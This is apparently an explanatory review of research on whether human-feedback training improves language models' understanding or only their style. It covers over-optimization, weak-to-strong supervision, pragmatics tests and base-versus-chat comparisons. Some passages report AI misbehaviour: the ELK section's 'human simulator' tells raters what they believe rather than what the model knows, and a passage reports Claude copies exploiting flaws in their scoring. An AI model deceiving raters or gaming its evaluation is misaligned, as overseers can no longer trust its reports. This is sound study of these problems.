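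Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO. Developers can instead collect new judgments on the updated model's answers and retrain the reward model. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), this reduced over-optimization, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

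A recent study asks how much a given number of judgments can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain over the starting model is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40% if p is near one. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimization.

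The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. The pattern held when noise changed about a third of the labels.

This simplified model treats post-training as using comparisons to pick the best of many random draws, a process that requires no comprehension. The good fit doesn't prove that real training works that way, because Aouad and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the answers. They only picked from, or reweighted, up to 8,192 answers it had already produced for each prompt. But the reward models had not been trained on the test prompts, so judgments on one set of questions improved selection on another. Nobody has yet tested the law with human preferences.

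### Retraining on outputs that people choose

People also select outputs outside formal RLHF projects. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, and the ones users pick have ended up in public training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on the chosen outputs of the last. It assumes that a person sees K outputs and picks one, with the probability of picking each proportional to e^r, where r is that output's reward.

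One round multiplies any output's share by less than K. With pairs (K = 2), an output that starts with a share of 0.001 therefore needs at least nine rounds to make up half of the model's outputs. When K is very large, k rounds again match RLHF with β = 1/k. The guaranteed improvement in each round is proportional to the variance of e^r among the current outputs, so selection stops helping once those outputs all score the same. A model trained only on chosen outputs ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start, which in the three-answer example are the convincing errors.

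Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier as the judge. When the classifier rewarded pictures for looking like aeroplanes, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded pictures for the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. This reward did not target any class, but some classes still grew at the expense of others because the classifier was more confident about them. Mixing in two real photographs for every generated one kept the classes roughly even while the average reward still rose.

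In similar experiments, however, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to counter malicious selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed, and finds that they can change as the model changes. For instance, readers who have seen the Earth's-shadow explanation many times might become more likely to approve it.

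### Reporting the truth and predicting the judge

So far an answer has been either right or wrong, with no account of how the model arrived at it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model trained to predict what security cameras will show. A planner uses these predictions to find actions whose footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look good whatever was happening. The prediction model may represent the tampering internally, since that helps it predict the footage. The problem is how to train the model to report what it represents.

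One approach is to ask the model questions about situations that people understand and reward the answers they judge correct. Two very different systems would do well. A direct translator turns the model's internal information into an answer, while a human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. When the person is right, both systems give the same answer and earn the same reward, so more questions of that kind cannot distinguish them. The human simulator earns more whenever the person is wrong.

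A model that acts as a human simulator could represent the Moon's phases correctly and still give the Earth's-shadow explanation to a rater who believes it. In that case, human feedback has changed only how the model turns its knowledge of the Moon into an answer. The model may even have become better at modelling people, which is a kind of comprehension but doesn't improve its understanding of astronomy.

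The Alignment Research Center, which published this work, held a contest for solutions. One idea in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporting systems whose answers respond more to the prediction model's internal state. In the organisers' counterexample, a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations compatible with what a person can see. Its answers would vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

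However, equal reward doesn't make the two systems equally likely to emerge. In the LessWrong discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, one participant objects that reward only strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded answer. A flawed reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to exploit the flaws. If pretraining has already made the truth easy to use, a few thousand imperfect judgments might strengthen the direct translator. The original argument still shows that reward alone can't rule out a human simulator.

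### Do strong models copy their supervisors' mistakes?

Weak-to-strong experiments test this by having a small model supervise a large one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and fine-tuned much larger base models from the GPT-4 family on those imperfect labels. A third set of models, trained on correct labels, showed what the large models could do. The main measure was the performance gap recovered:

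(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but above 40% when the two models were closer in size. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answer people would prefer, the task closest to human feedback.

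The students copied some errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so some of that agreement was on wrong labels. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. But larger students copied fewer of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues also rewarded students for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

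A supervisor cannot pass on knowledge it lacks, so the student's advantage must come from its pretraining. Burns and colleagues describe the supervisor's job as drawing out what the strong model already knows. In some of the language tasks, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well for the largest models as fine-tuning on correct labels. The experiments therefore show that imperfect judgments can improve a model's use of what it already represents, and that its answers can be better than the judge's. They don't show that judgments build new representations. The students also learned by imitating labels, without reinforcement learning.

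Models may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably have good representations of human behaviour, whereas their student models may have had no easy way to represent a small model's mistakes. The Earth's-shadow explanation is common online, so a language model could easily learn to repeat it.

Recent theory gives some support to this worry. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) shows that the errors a student corrects depend on how its representations differ from its supervisor's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn by linear methods, and finds that they inherit the errors they can represent but not the others. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set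 and 6 with the other. The paper also proves that unlabelled data, however plentiful, is not always enough to determine which supervisor to trust, so developers need some answers they know are correct.

The size of the benefit also varies widely between mathematical models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple networks in which the student's error can shrink to the order of the square of the teacher's, but under other conditions the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student with plenty of data can correct its teacher's labels early in training and then get worse if training continues, much like the students on the preference task.

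Better training methods have proved hard to transfer. In 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 search for ways to recover more of the gap (*Automated alignment researchers*). The copies beat a human team on the test, but according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared on a production model. Anthropic also reported that the copies exploited flaws in the scoring in ways it had not expected, so the search was also subject to over-optimization.

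A small test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used real people as the weak supervisors, on a task where base models far outperform humans. Five annotators labelled 48 examples, and only 53.8% of the labels were right. Neither prompting the base model with these labels nor commercial post-training brought out its full ability. A method that used only the model's own judgments, with no human labels, did better. But that method failed when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because that rule was not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

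*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods, as well as training on easy questions to improve answers to hard ones, on data where some other feature stood out more than truth. No method worked reliably, and combining them helped only partly. Whether a rater is likely to believe an answer could be one such feature.

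## Language and reasoning tests before and after human feedback

The simplest way to find out whether human feedback improves comprehension is to give a model the same questions before and after training on that feedback. Researchers have done this with language tests, psychology experiments, exams and mathematics problems. But most of them compared released models, whose post-training combines human feedback with other signals, so if the assistant does better than its base model, human feedback may or may not be the reason.

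### Inferring an unstated meaning

Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work." Most people would take this as a refusal. Linguists call this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. It makes a good test of comprehension because nothing in the wording of the reply means "no", so the hearer has to know that someone who is working can't be at a party.

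Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested a wide range of models on 600 of these exchanges. They added "which means no" or "which means yes" to the end of each exchange and counted an item as correct if the model gave the right ending the higher probability. Probabilities weren't available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those two had to write the word. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

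The models fall into four groups by training: base models, models fine-tuned on dialogue, models fine-tuned on standard benchmarks with one instruction per benchmark, and models fine-tuned with a separate instruction for each example. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models with zero, one and five worked examples in the prompt.

| Training | Model | None | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
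| Base | GPT-3 175B | 57.7% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Base | Cohere 52B | 58.5% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| Dialogue | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per benchmark | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| One instruction per example | Cohere-command 52B | 60.2% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| One instruction per example | text-davinci-002 | 70.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| One instruction per example | text-davinci-003 | 71.2% | 74.3% | 79.7% |
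| One instruction per example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% |

Ruis and colleagues suspect that the variety of tasks explains the difference. When every training example has its own instruction, the model has to work out each time what the writer wants, much as a hearer does with an implicature. A model can ignore an instruction shared by thousands of examples and simply learn what to do with that dataset. They did not test this explanation, and the groups also differ in size, since BlenderBot and Flan-T5 are much smaller than most of the others.

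The Cohere models give the cleanest comparison, because Cohere made the command model by fine-tuning its own base model. The two scored nearly the same without worked examples, but with five, the command model scored ten points higher. When Ruis and colleagues replaced the answers in the examples with random ones, the command model's accuracy did not fall. The examples had evidently shown it only that the answer should be yes or no, and taught it nothing about implicature, so its score without them understated what it could do.

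*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) reports that text-davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 from RLHF. With five worked examples, they scored 79.6% and 79.7% respectively. The RLHF model pulled ahead, by 83.6% to 80.1%, only when the prompt had them reason in writing before answering. This comparison does not isolate human feedback, because text-davinci-002 was also trained partly to imitate outputs that labellers had rated highly, and OpenAI never published exactly how it trained either model. As far as these two models show, optimising against a reward model added little to what fine-tuning had already achieved.

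Written reasoning also raised GPT-4's score from 82.0% to 86.5%, the human average. In one exchange, a person asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is a bus. GPT-4 got this wrong under all six wordings of the prompt when it answered directly, but right under five of the six when it reasoned first. Its weights had not changed, so it must already have had the necessary knowledge but not used it when answering directly.

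### Newer models and harder questions

Base models scored near chance in 2022, but newer ones do much better. Ruis and colleagues had extrapolated that a base model like GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reran the test without worked examples on newer base models. OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 71.7%, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 75.5%. GPT-3, with 25 times as many parameters as OLMo-2 7B, had scored 57.7%. A small base model now does about as well as text-davinci-002 did without examples. Some of the improvement may come from instructions and chatbot conversations in newer pretraining text, or from the test items themselves, which had been public for years.

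Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *PUB*, used 14 tasks with 28,000 multiple-choice questions about implied meanings, hidden assumptions and what words refer to, to test Meta's Llama 2 before and after post-training. This comparison is better evidence about human feedback than most, because the post-trained chat versions went through RLHF on preferences that Meta had collected from people. The chat versions did slightly better than the base versions on most tasks. The advantage was clearest in the small models and nearly disappeared in the largest. Sravanthi and colleagues used each model's best result from several set-ups, with and without worked examples, so a base model did not score lower merely because it handled one format badly. That may be one reason the gap was so narrow.

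Human feedback may also matter less than the choice of test. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, gave models a numbered list of possible interpretations to choose from. In one item, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable. The right answer is that Jane doesn't want to talk about him. The literal answer is that she loves the latte, and a reader who only matches words might decide that the man makes good coffee. A 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, trained without human feedback, reached high accuracy, as did text-davinci-002. When these two models were wrong, they tended to pick the literal answer, as people do. Yet a larger Flan-T5 scored only about 61% on exchanges like Esther and Juan's. Numbered options are probably closer to what Flan-T5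 saw in training.

The largest reported gains are on a test that asks the model for an explanation. Yu and colleagues collected 650 situations with two possible replies and showed each pair of replies in both orders. For example, when a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?", someone might say that they have been slacking off and need to catch up, or ask, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why they might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 compared the explanations from successive versions of the same model.

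For OLMo-2 7B, the judge preferred the supervised fine-tuned model's explanations to the base model's 73% of the time, and preferred those written after preference training with DPO to the fine-tuned model's 80% of the time. At 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning made the explanations slightly worse, with the base model winning 57% of comparisons, but the DPO model then beat the fine-tuned one 92% of the time. The researchers could attribute these changes to particular training stages because the Allen Institute releases its models after each one.

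Still, it is hard to know how much of the gain reflects better understanding rather than better presentation. The judge, GPT-4.1, used reference explanations written by another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, though three people had to approve each one. Two human raters agreed reasonably well with GPT-4.1 on a sample, but people like well-organised prose too, so they may have favoured the same presentation. Yu and colleagues ran the yes-or-no test, where style can't help, only on base models. The preference labels came largely from AI models, not from people.

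Changing the prompt can also improve how a model handles implied meaning. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) looked at remarks such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", which is a request for guidance. When they added instructions that drew out the implied request, people rated the replies as more relevant and of better quality. The weights stayed the same, so the models already had the ability and needed only the instructions to use it. RLHF could easily train them to use it without those instructions.

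### Answering like a person

*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared people with the original GPT-3 davinci, a version fine-tuned on instructions, and a version trained with RLHF. The tasks tested judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable, knowledge of how everyday events usually go, and subject–verb agreement, where people are prone to slips such as "the key to the cabinets are". The RLHF version was the most human-like, even in its mistakes, and its uncertainty was closely tied to how much people differed from one another. The work appeared as a one-page abstract without numerical results, so the size of the effect is unclear.

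*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a far larger comparison, suggests the opposite. It assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each model was scored on the probability it gave to the participant's response, using the same −log p penalty as in pretraining. Across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model predicted participants' responses better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. It was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning.

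The two findings may not conflict. In the Qwen family, the gap was only 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 but 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Post-training was much lighter when OpenAI made the GPT-3 versions. Its main effect may have been to get the model to do the task at all, which would make the model look more like a human participant. Not all post-training is harmful. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's responses from earlier experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

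These results may not measure comprehension, because a model can score well by predicting people's mistakes. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a word existed in English and another if it did not, and one participant pressed the "does not exist" key for "seaplane". A model does well on that trial if it expects the mistake. A model that confidently gives the correct answer does worse, though it knows more English. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) found something similar in bargaining and other strategic games. Across 120 pairs of models, base models beat post-trained ones at predicting people's choices by nearly ten to one. The result reversed in settings where people were more likely to follow game theory.

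Post-trained models may look less human partly because they put nearly all their probability on one answer, while people vary. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) found that alignment training makes models' concepts less diverse, which fits badly with the claim that RLHF makes a model's uncertainty resemble human disagreement. But overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because it alone would not change which answer a model ranks as most likely, and Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also picked people's actual responses less often.

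Reading times show even more clearly that being human-like and understanding are different things. People slow down at words they don't expect. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability. A word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with 12.5% has 3 bits. Kuribayashi and colleagues measured how much adding a language model's surprisal improved a statistical model that predicted reading times from word length and frequency.

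Kuribayashi and colleagues concluded that post-training often makes models fit reading times less well, and they suspected RLHF in particular, but their evidence is more mixed. They tried three measures of predictability on two sets of reading times. For the three sizes of Llama 2, the fit was worse after RLHF in 12 of 18 comparisons, but with ordinary surprisal it was better in four of six. For Falcon, which its developers fine-tuned without RLHF, the fit improved in nine of 12. The two families differ in many other ways, as Kuribayashi and colleagues admit.

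A better fit to human reading times wouldn't be evidence of better comprehension. On one dataset, the best fit using surprisal came from a version of OPT, a Meta base model, with only 125 million parameters, while the 66-billion-parameter version did much worse. Large models predict rare names and technical terms better than most people do. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, confirmed the trade-off by training models directly on human reading times, which made them better at predicting reading times but worse at predicting text and performing other language tasks.

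Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, who conducted the GPT-3 study, are more interested in what feedback does for human learners. *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (2025) argues that people learn language through conversation as well as exposure. That may be right about children, but a child gets answers to questions, not just a score like a model trained on human ratings.

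### Exam scores and calibration

For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI did not compare free-response answers, because a model that follows instructions has an advantage there regardless of what it knows.

Post-training damaged the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its answers are correct when it gives them a probability of 80%. On part of a large multiple-choice benchmark, the average gap between the model's probability and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 points after.

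Post-training can worsen a model's calibration without changing its test score. Suppose a base model gives one of two answers a probability of 70% and is right in 70% of such cases. If post-training squares both probabilities and rescales them, the 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. The model still picks the same answer and gets the same score, but it is now overconfident. The reweighting formula for RLHF gives exactly this result if each answer's reward is β times the logarithm of its starting probability, so that answers that were already more probable get higher rewards.

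Post-training as a whole hardly changed GPT-4's score, which is good evidence that human feedback didn't add much factual knowledge. It is weaker evidence about comprehension, because a student who learns to explain the Moon's phases better may not get any more multiple-choice questions right. Developers have since put far more work into post-training, much of it with automatically checked rewards, so post-training may change current models' scores more.

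### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

These comparisons are hard to interpret partly because researchers can test what a model knows about language in two ways. They can ask it which of two sentences is grammatical, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is". Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy tried both in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) and found that asking generally made the models look less capable. Similarly, when Kuribayashi and colleagues asked models how hard people would find each word to process, the answers predicted reading times less well than the models' probabilities did.

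A wrong answer to a direct question doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information. The model may have misinterpreted the question or failed to put what it represents into words. This affects base models most. Measuring probabilities can also bias the comparison, because post-training changes them. Kuribayashi and colleagues had to leave out the first word of every sentence, where the post-trained models tended to assign high probability to a phrase like "Sure, here is my answer". A difference between models is much stronger evidence if it appears with both methods than if it appears only with the method that favours the higher-scoring model.

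Post-trained models can have trouble with format too. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested eight pairs of base and post-trained models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Without worked examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 91% and the post-trained version only 58%. With eight examples, the scores were 95% and 92%. Eight examples are too few to teach arithmetic, so the post-trained model must have been able to solve most of these problems already. The prompt also required the post-trained model to put its reasoning and answer in a particular data format, while the base model could write freely and a small model picked out its answer.

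The comparison was also unfair because the post-trained models' attempts varied less. Each model got 20 attempts at a problem and needed only one correct answer. The base models' attempts differed because they began with different tokens. The post-trained models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which raises every token's probability to the 20th power before rescaling. If the most likely token has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, the model will choose the most likely one 99.97% of the time, so its 20 attempts will be almost identical. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 20, but if all 20 attempts are the same, the chance stays at 30%.

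Munjal and colleagues also report that most base models did better than their post-trained versions on medical calculations, but some of those figures look wrong. Two unrelated base models, SmolLM 3B and Llama 3B, have identical scores in six of seven categories. In all seven, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen given no examples has the same scores as a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen given one. The paper is useful mainly for showing how much the results depend on the prompt and the sampling method, and it can't establish that post-training damages reasoning.

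### Changing the surface but not the problem

A model might do well on a familiar test because it has seen the same or similar questions before. Testers can guard against this by changing the questions' surface details, most easily the names and numbers. If a model can work out how many sheep a farmer has left after selling 5 of 12, it should also be able to work out how many coins Leila has left after spending 8 of 17.

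A more demanding test changes a rule. In ordinary arithmetic, 15 + 26 is 41. In base nine, where the digits stop at 8, it is 42, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. A model that understands carrying should be able to do both, but one that has mostly memorised sums will tend to answer 41. Another test is whether a model can use a concept it can define. It might correctly explain what an implicature is, then fail to write a reply that implies a refusal without stating it.

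A fall in the post-trained model's score on such a test isn't enough, because the base model might fall just as far. One needs to know how much of the gain from post-training survives the change:

(post-trained score − base score on altered questions) / (post-trained score − base score on original questions)

Suppose a base model scores 60% on the original questions and 50% on the altered ones, while the post-trained model scores 80% and 70%. Both scores rise by 20 points, so the full gain carries over to the altered questions. If the post-trained model instead scores 52% on the altered questions, only a tenth of the gain carries over, and post-training has mostly taught the model to handle the familiar versions.

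Few studies report scores from both before and after post-training on both standard and altered problems. Munjal and colleagues come close with Math-Perturb Hard, a set of mathematics problems that look like well-known ones but need a different method. The usual test instead changes a problem's surface and keeps the method the same. Some of the new problems may also just be harder. The post-trained version of Qwen3 14B fell from 78% on a standard set to 40% on this one. With another grading program, it fell from 84% to 68%, less than half as much, which suggests that much of the first drop was due to how the answers were written. Because the study gives no results for base models on the altered problems, it can't show whether post-training made the models more brittle, less brittle or neither.

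*Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems. A small model fine-tuned on Tülu 3's example answers did 44.4% worse on the changed problems than on the originals. When its training also included plain arithmetic exercises, the drop was 25.9%. Post-training data can therefore affect how well a model handles new numbers. However, the comparison is between two fine-tuned models, neither of which was trained with human feedback.

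In one of the pragmatics tests of Llama 2, the model reads a figurative sentence and chooses its meaning. For example, if a former slave "tasted freedom shortly before she died", the correct reading is that she was briefly free. Sravanthi and colleagues added a hint that explained either why the correct reading was right or why the incorrect one was wrong. Either hint reveals the answer to anyone who understands it, and people's accuracy differed by only about one point between the two. But the hint about the incorrect reading shares more words with that reading, and all the models, including the chat versions, did much worse with it, by about 20 points on average. So RLHF did not stop shared words from leading the chat versions towards the wrong answer.

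Existing models allow better experiments. OLMo-2 checkpoints are available after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so anyone could test all three on original and altered questions to see where a gain appears and whether it lasts. But the result would mostly concern AI-generated preferences. To learn what human judgments add, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model that differ only in whether their training includes human preferences.

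## Whether later training teaches ability or only style

In many of the before-and-after tests, the gain from post-training shrank once the base model got a few worked examples or a better prompt. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*, would explain this. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its "knowledge and capabilities" in pretraining. If that is right, human judgments can at most help a model use what it already has. Zhou and colleagues predicted that if later training only teaches a model which format to use with people, a small number of examples should be enough.

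### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested whether later training teaches ability or only style by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, to imitate just 1,000 answers, with no preference data and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from forums and how-to sites, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. All the answers date from spring 2023.

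The comparison with text-davinci-003 is weak evidence about training, because LIMA was built on a different base model. LIMA's win over a version of the same LLaMA model trained to imitate 52,000 examples is more informative. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to LIMA's training set, the share of excellent replies in live dialogue rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations can hardly have taught a model to converse, so it must have already had most of that ability.

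However, in the main test people chose which answer they preferred, and people's preferences depend partly on length and layout. The test therefore shows that a model can learn an attractive style from very few examples. A model might still need many more examples to learn mathematics, and people voting for the answer they prefer could easily miss the difference.

### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

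If post-training only selects a format, a prompt should be able to select it too. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with some general instructions and three sample exchanges. The sample answers respond to the question in a friendly tone, list points in order and end with a summary. OpenAI models graded replies from base and chat models out of five on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and depth. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain question template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of the chat version, which had gone through RLHF. For Llama 2 7B, the chat version averaged 4.47, higher than the base version's 4.33 with URIAL.

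Lin and colleagues also looked at where a chat model's token choices differ from its base model's. They had the chat model write an answer, then gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama 2 7B, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In one answer about a dog breed, the two models matched on the key word "Chihuahua" and on the dog's weight. The differences were mostly in words like "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and they became rarer as the answer went on.

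This makes the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was continuing text that the chat model had written, so it never had to start the answer itself. If it had a 77.7% chance of matching the chat model at each token, independently of the other tokens, it would reproduce a 20-token sentence less than 1% of the time. Most tokens in any text are also easy to predict, so two models with very different abilities could agree on most of them. A single disagreement can still decide whether an answer is right.

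Prompting also works less well on stronger models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tests URIAL on a benchmark where the user asks a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of ten.

| Model | First question, base with URIAL | First question, post-trained | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, post-trained |
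|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

With the URIAL prompt, GPT-4's base model did barely better than Llama 2's on the first question and worse on the follow-up. GPT-4 is a far stronger model, so the prompt evidently did not bring out its full ability. Follow-up answers suffered partly because each sample exchange in the prompt had only one question. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B samples with two questions, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the post-trained version's 7.73.

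Lin and colleagues also found that the samples account for only part of URIAL's success. With models set to always choose the most likely token and penalise repetition, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions with no prompt, against 7.00 with URIAL. In a further test, removing the questions from the samples made almost no difference. Pairing the questions with answers on unrelated subjects cut the score to 4.13, well below the model's score with no samples.

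These failures don't prove that the base models lacked the ability, because three examples may not be the right way to elicit it. But Lin and colleagues themselves thought that coding and mathematics might still need training.

### Changing only the final layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is restyling. A language model's last step is simple. The earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and the final layer multiplies h by a matrix, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze everything in a base model except this matrix. They then trained an adjustment, ΔW, so that the probabilities from

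(W + ΔW) × h

came as close as possible to those of the post-trained model on the same text. The earlier layers still process a question exactly as they did before, so the adjusted model can only choose its words differently on the basis of the same h. Chen and colleagues call whatever the adjustment captures superficial knowledge.

Llama 2 7B solved 3.7% of the GSM8K word problems as a base model and 23.0% as a chat model. With the adjustment, the base model solved 14.0%, so the adjustment reproduced 10.3 of the 19.3 points gained, or 53%. The same calculation for their other models and tests gives these shares:

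| Model | Maths | True and informative answers | Avoiding harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 67% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% |

For the two Llama 2 models together, the adjustment accounted for 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It removed toxic answers completely in all four models. Refusing a harmful request seems to take little more than choosing different opening words, but the final layer often can't provide what is needed to solve a maths problem.

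One problem asks for the total cost of 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. The chat model multiplied each price by its quantity and added $204, $160 and $330 to get the correct answer, $694. The adjusted model wrote out the same three products but added them incorrectly and answered $894. Even when the base model was continuing the chat model's own working, its first choice for the first digit of the total was 8 instead of 6. Lin and colleagues count this as one disagreement among dozens of tokens.

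"Superficial" is a slightly misleading name for the adjustment, because a change of style can make a model more accurate. An opening such as "To find the total cost" leads the model to write down its steps, and each written step becomes input for the next. The rest of the gain need not come from new knowledge either. The earlier layers may hold information that never reaches h in a usable form, and post-training may only pass it on. That would still be a change in readout, and researchers would have to look inside the models to detect it.

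Chen and colleagues also trained a cruder adjustment that uses only the base model's highest token scores, so it can be moved between models. They trained it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and applied it to the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model's maths score rose by 10.2 points, compared with 7.4 for the smaller model, presumably because the larger model had more ability for the new style to bring out.

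The split should be read with some caution because the adjustment was trained on 1,000 maths questions of the same kind as the test, so it may include some patterns specific to those problems. Llama 2's chat versions were also trained with both imitation and human preferences, so the figures cannot show which produced the deeper part of the gain.

### More examples and fewer wrong answers

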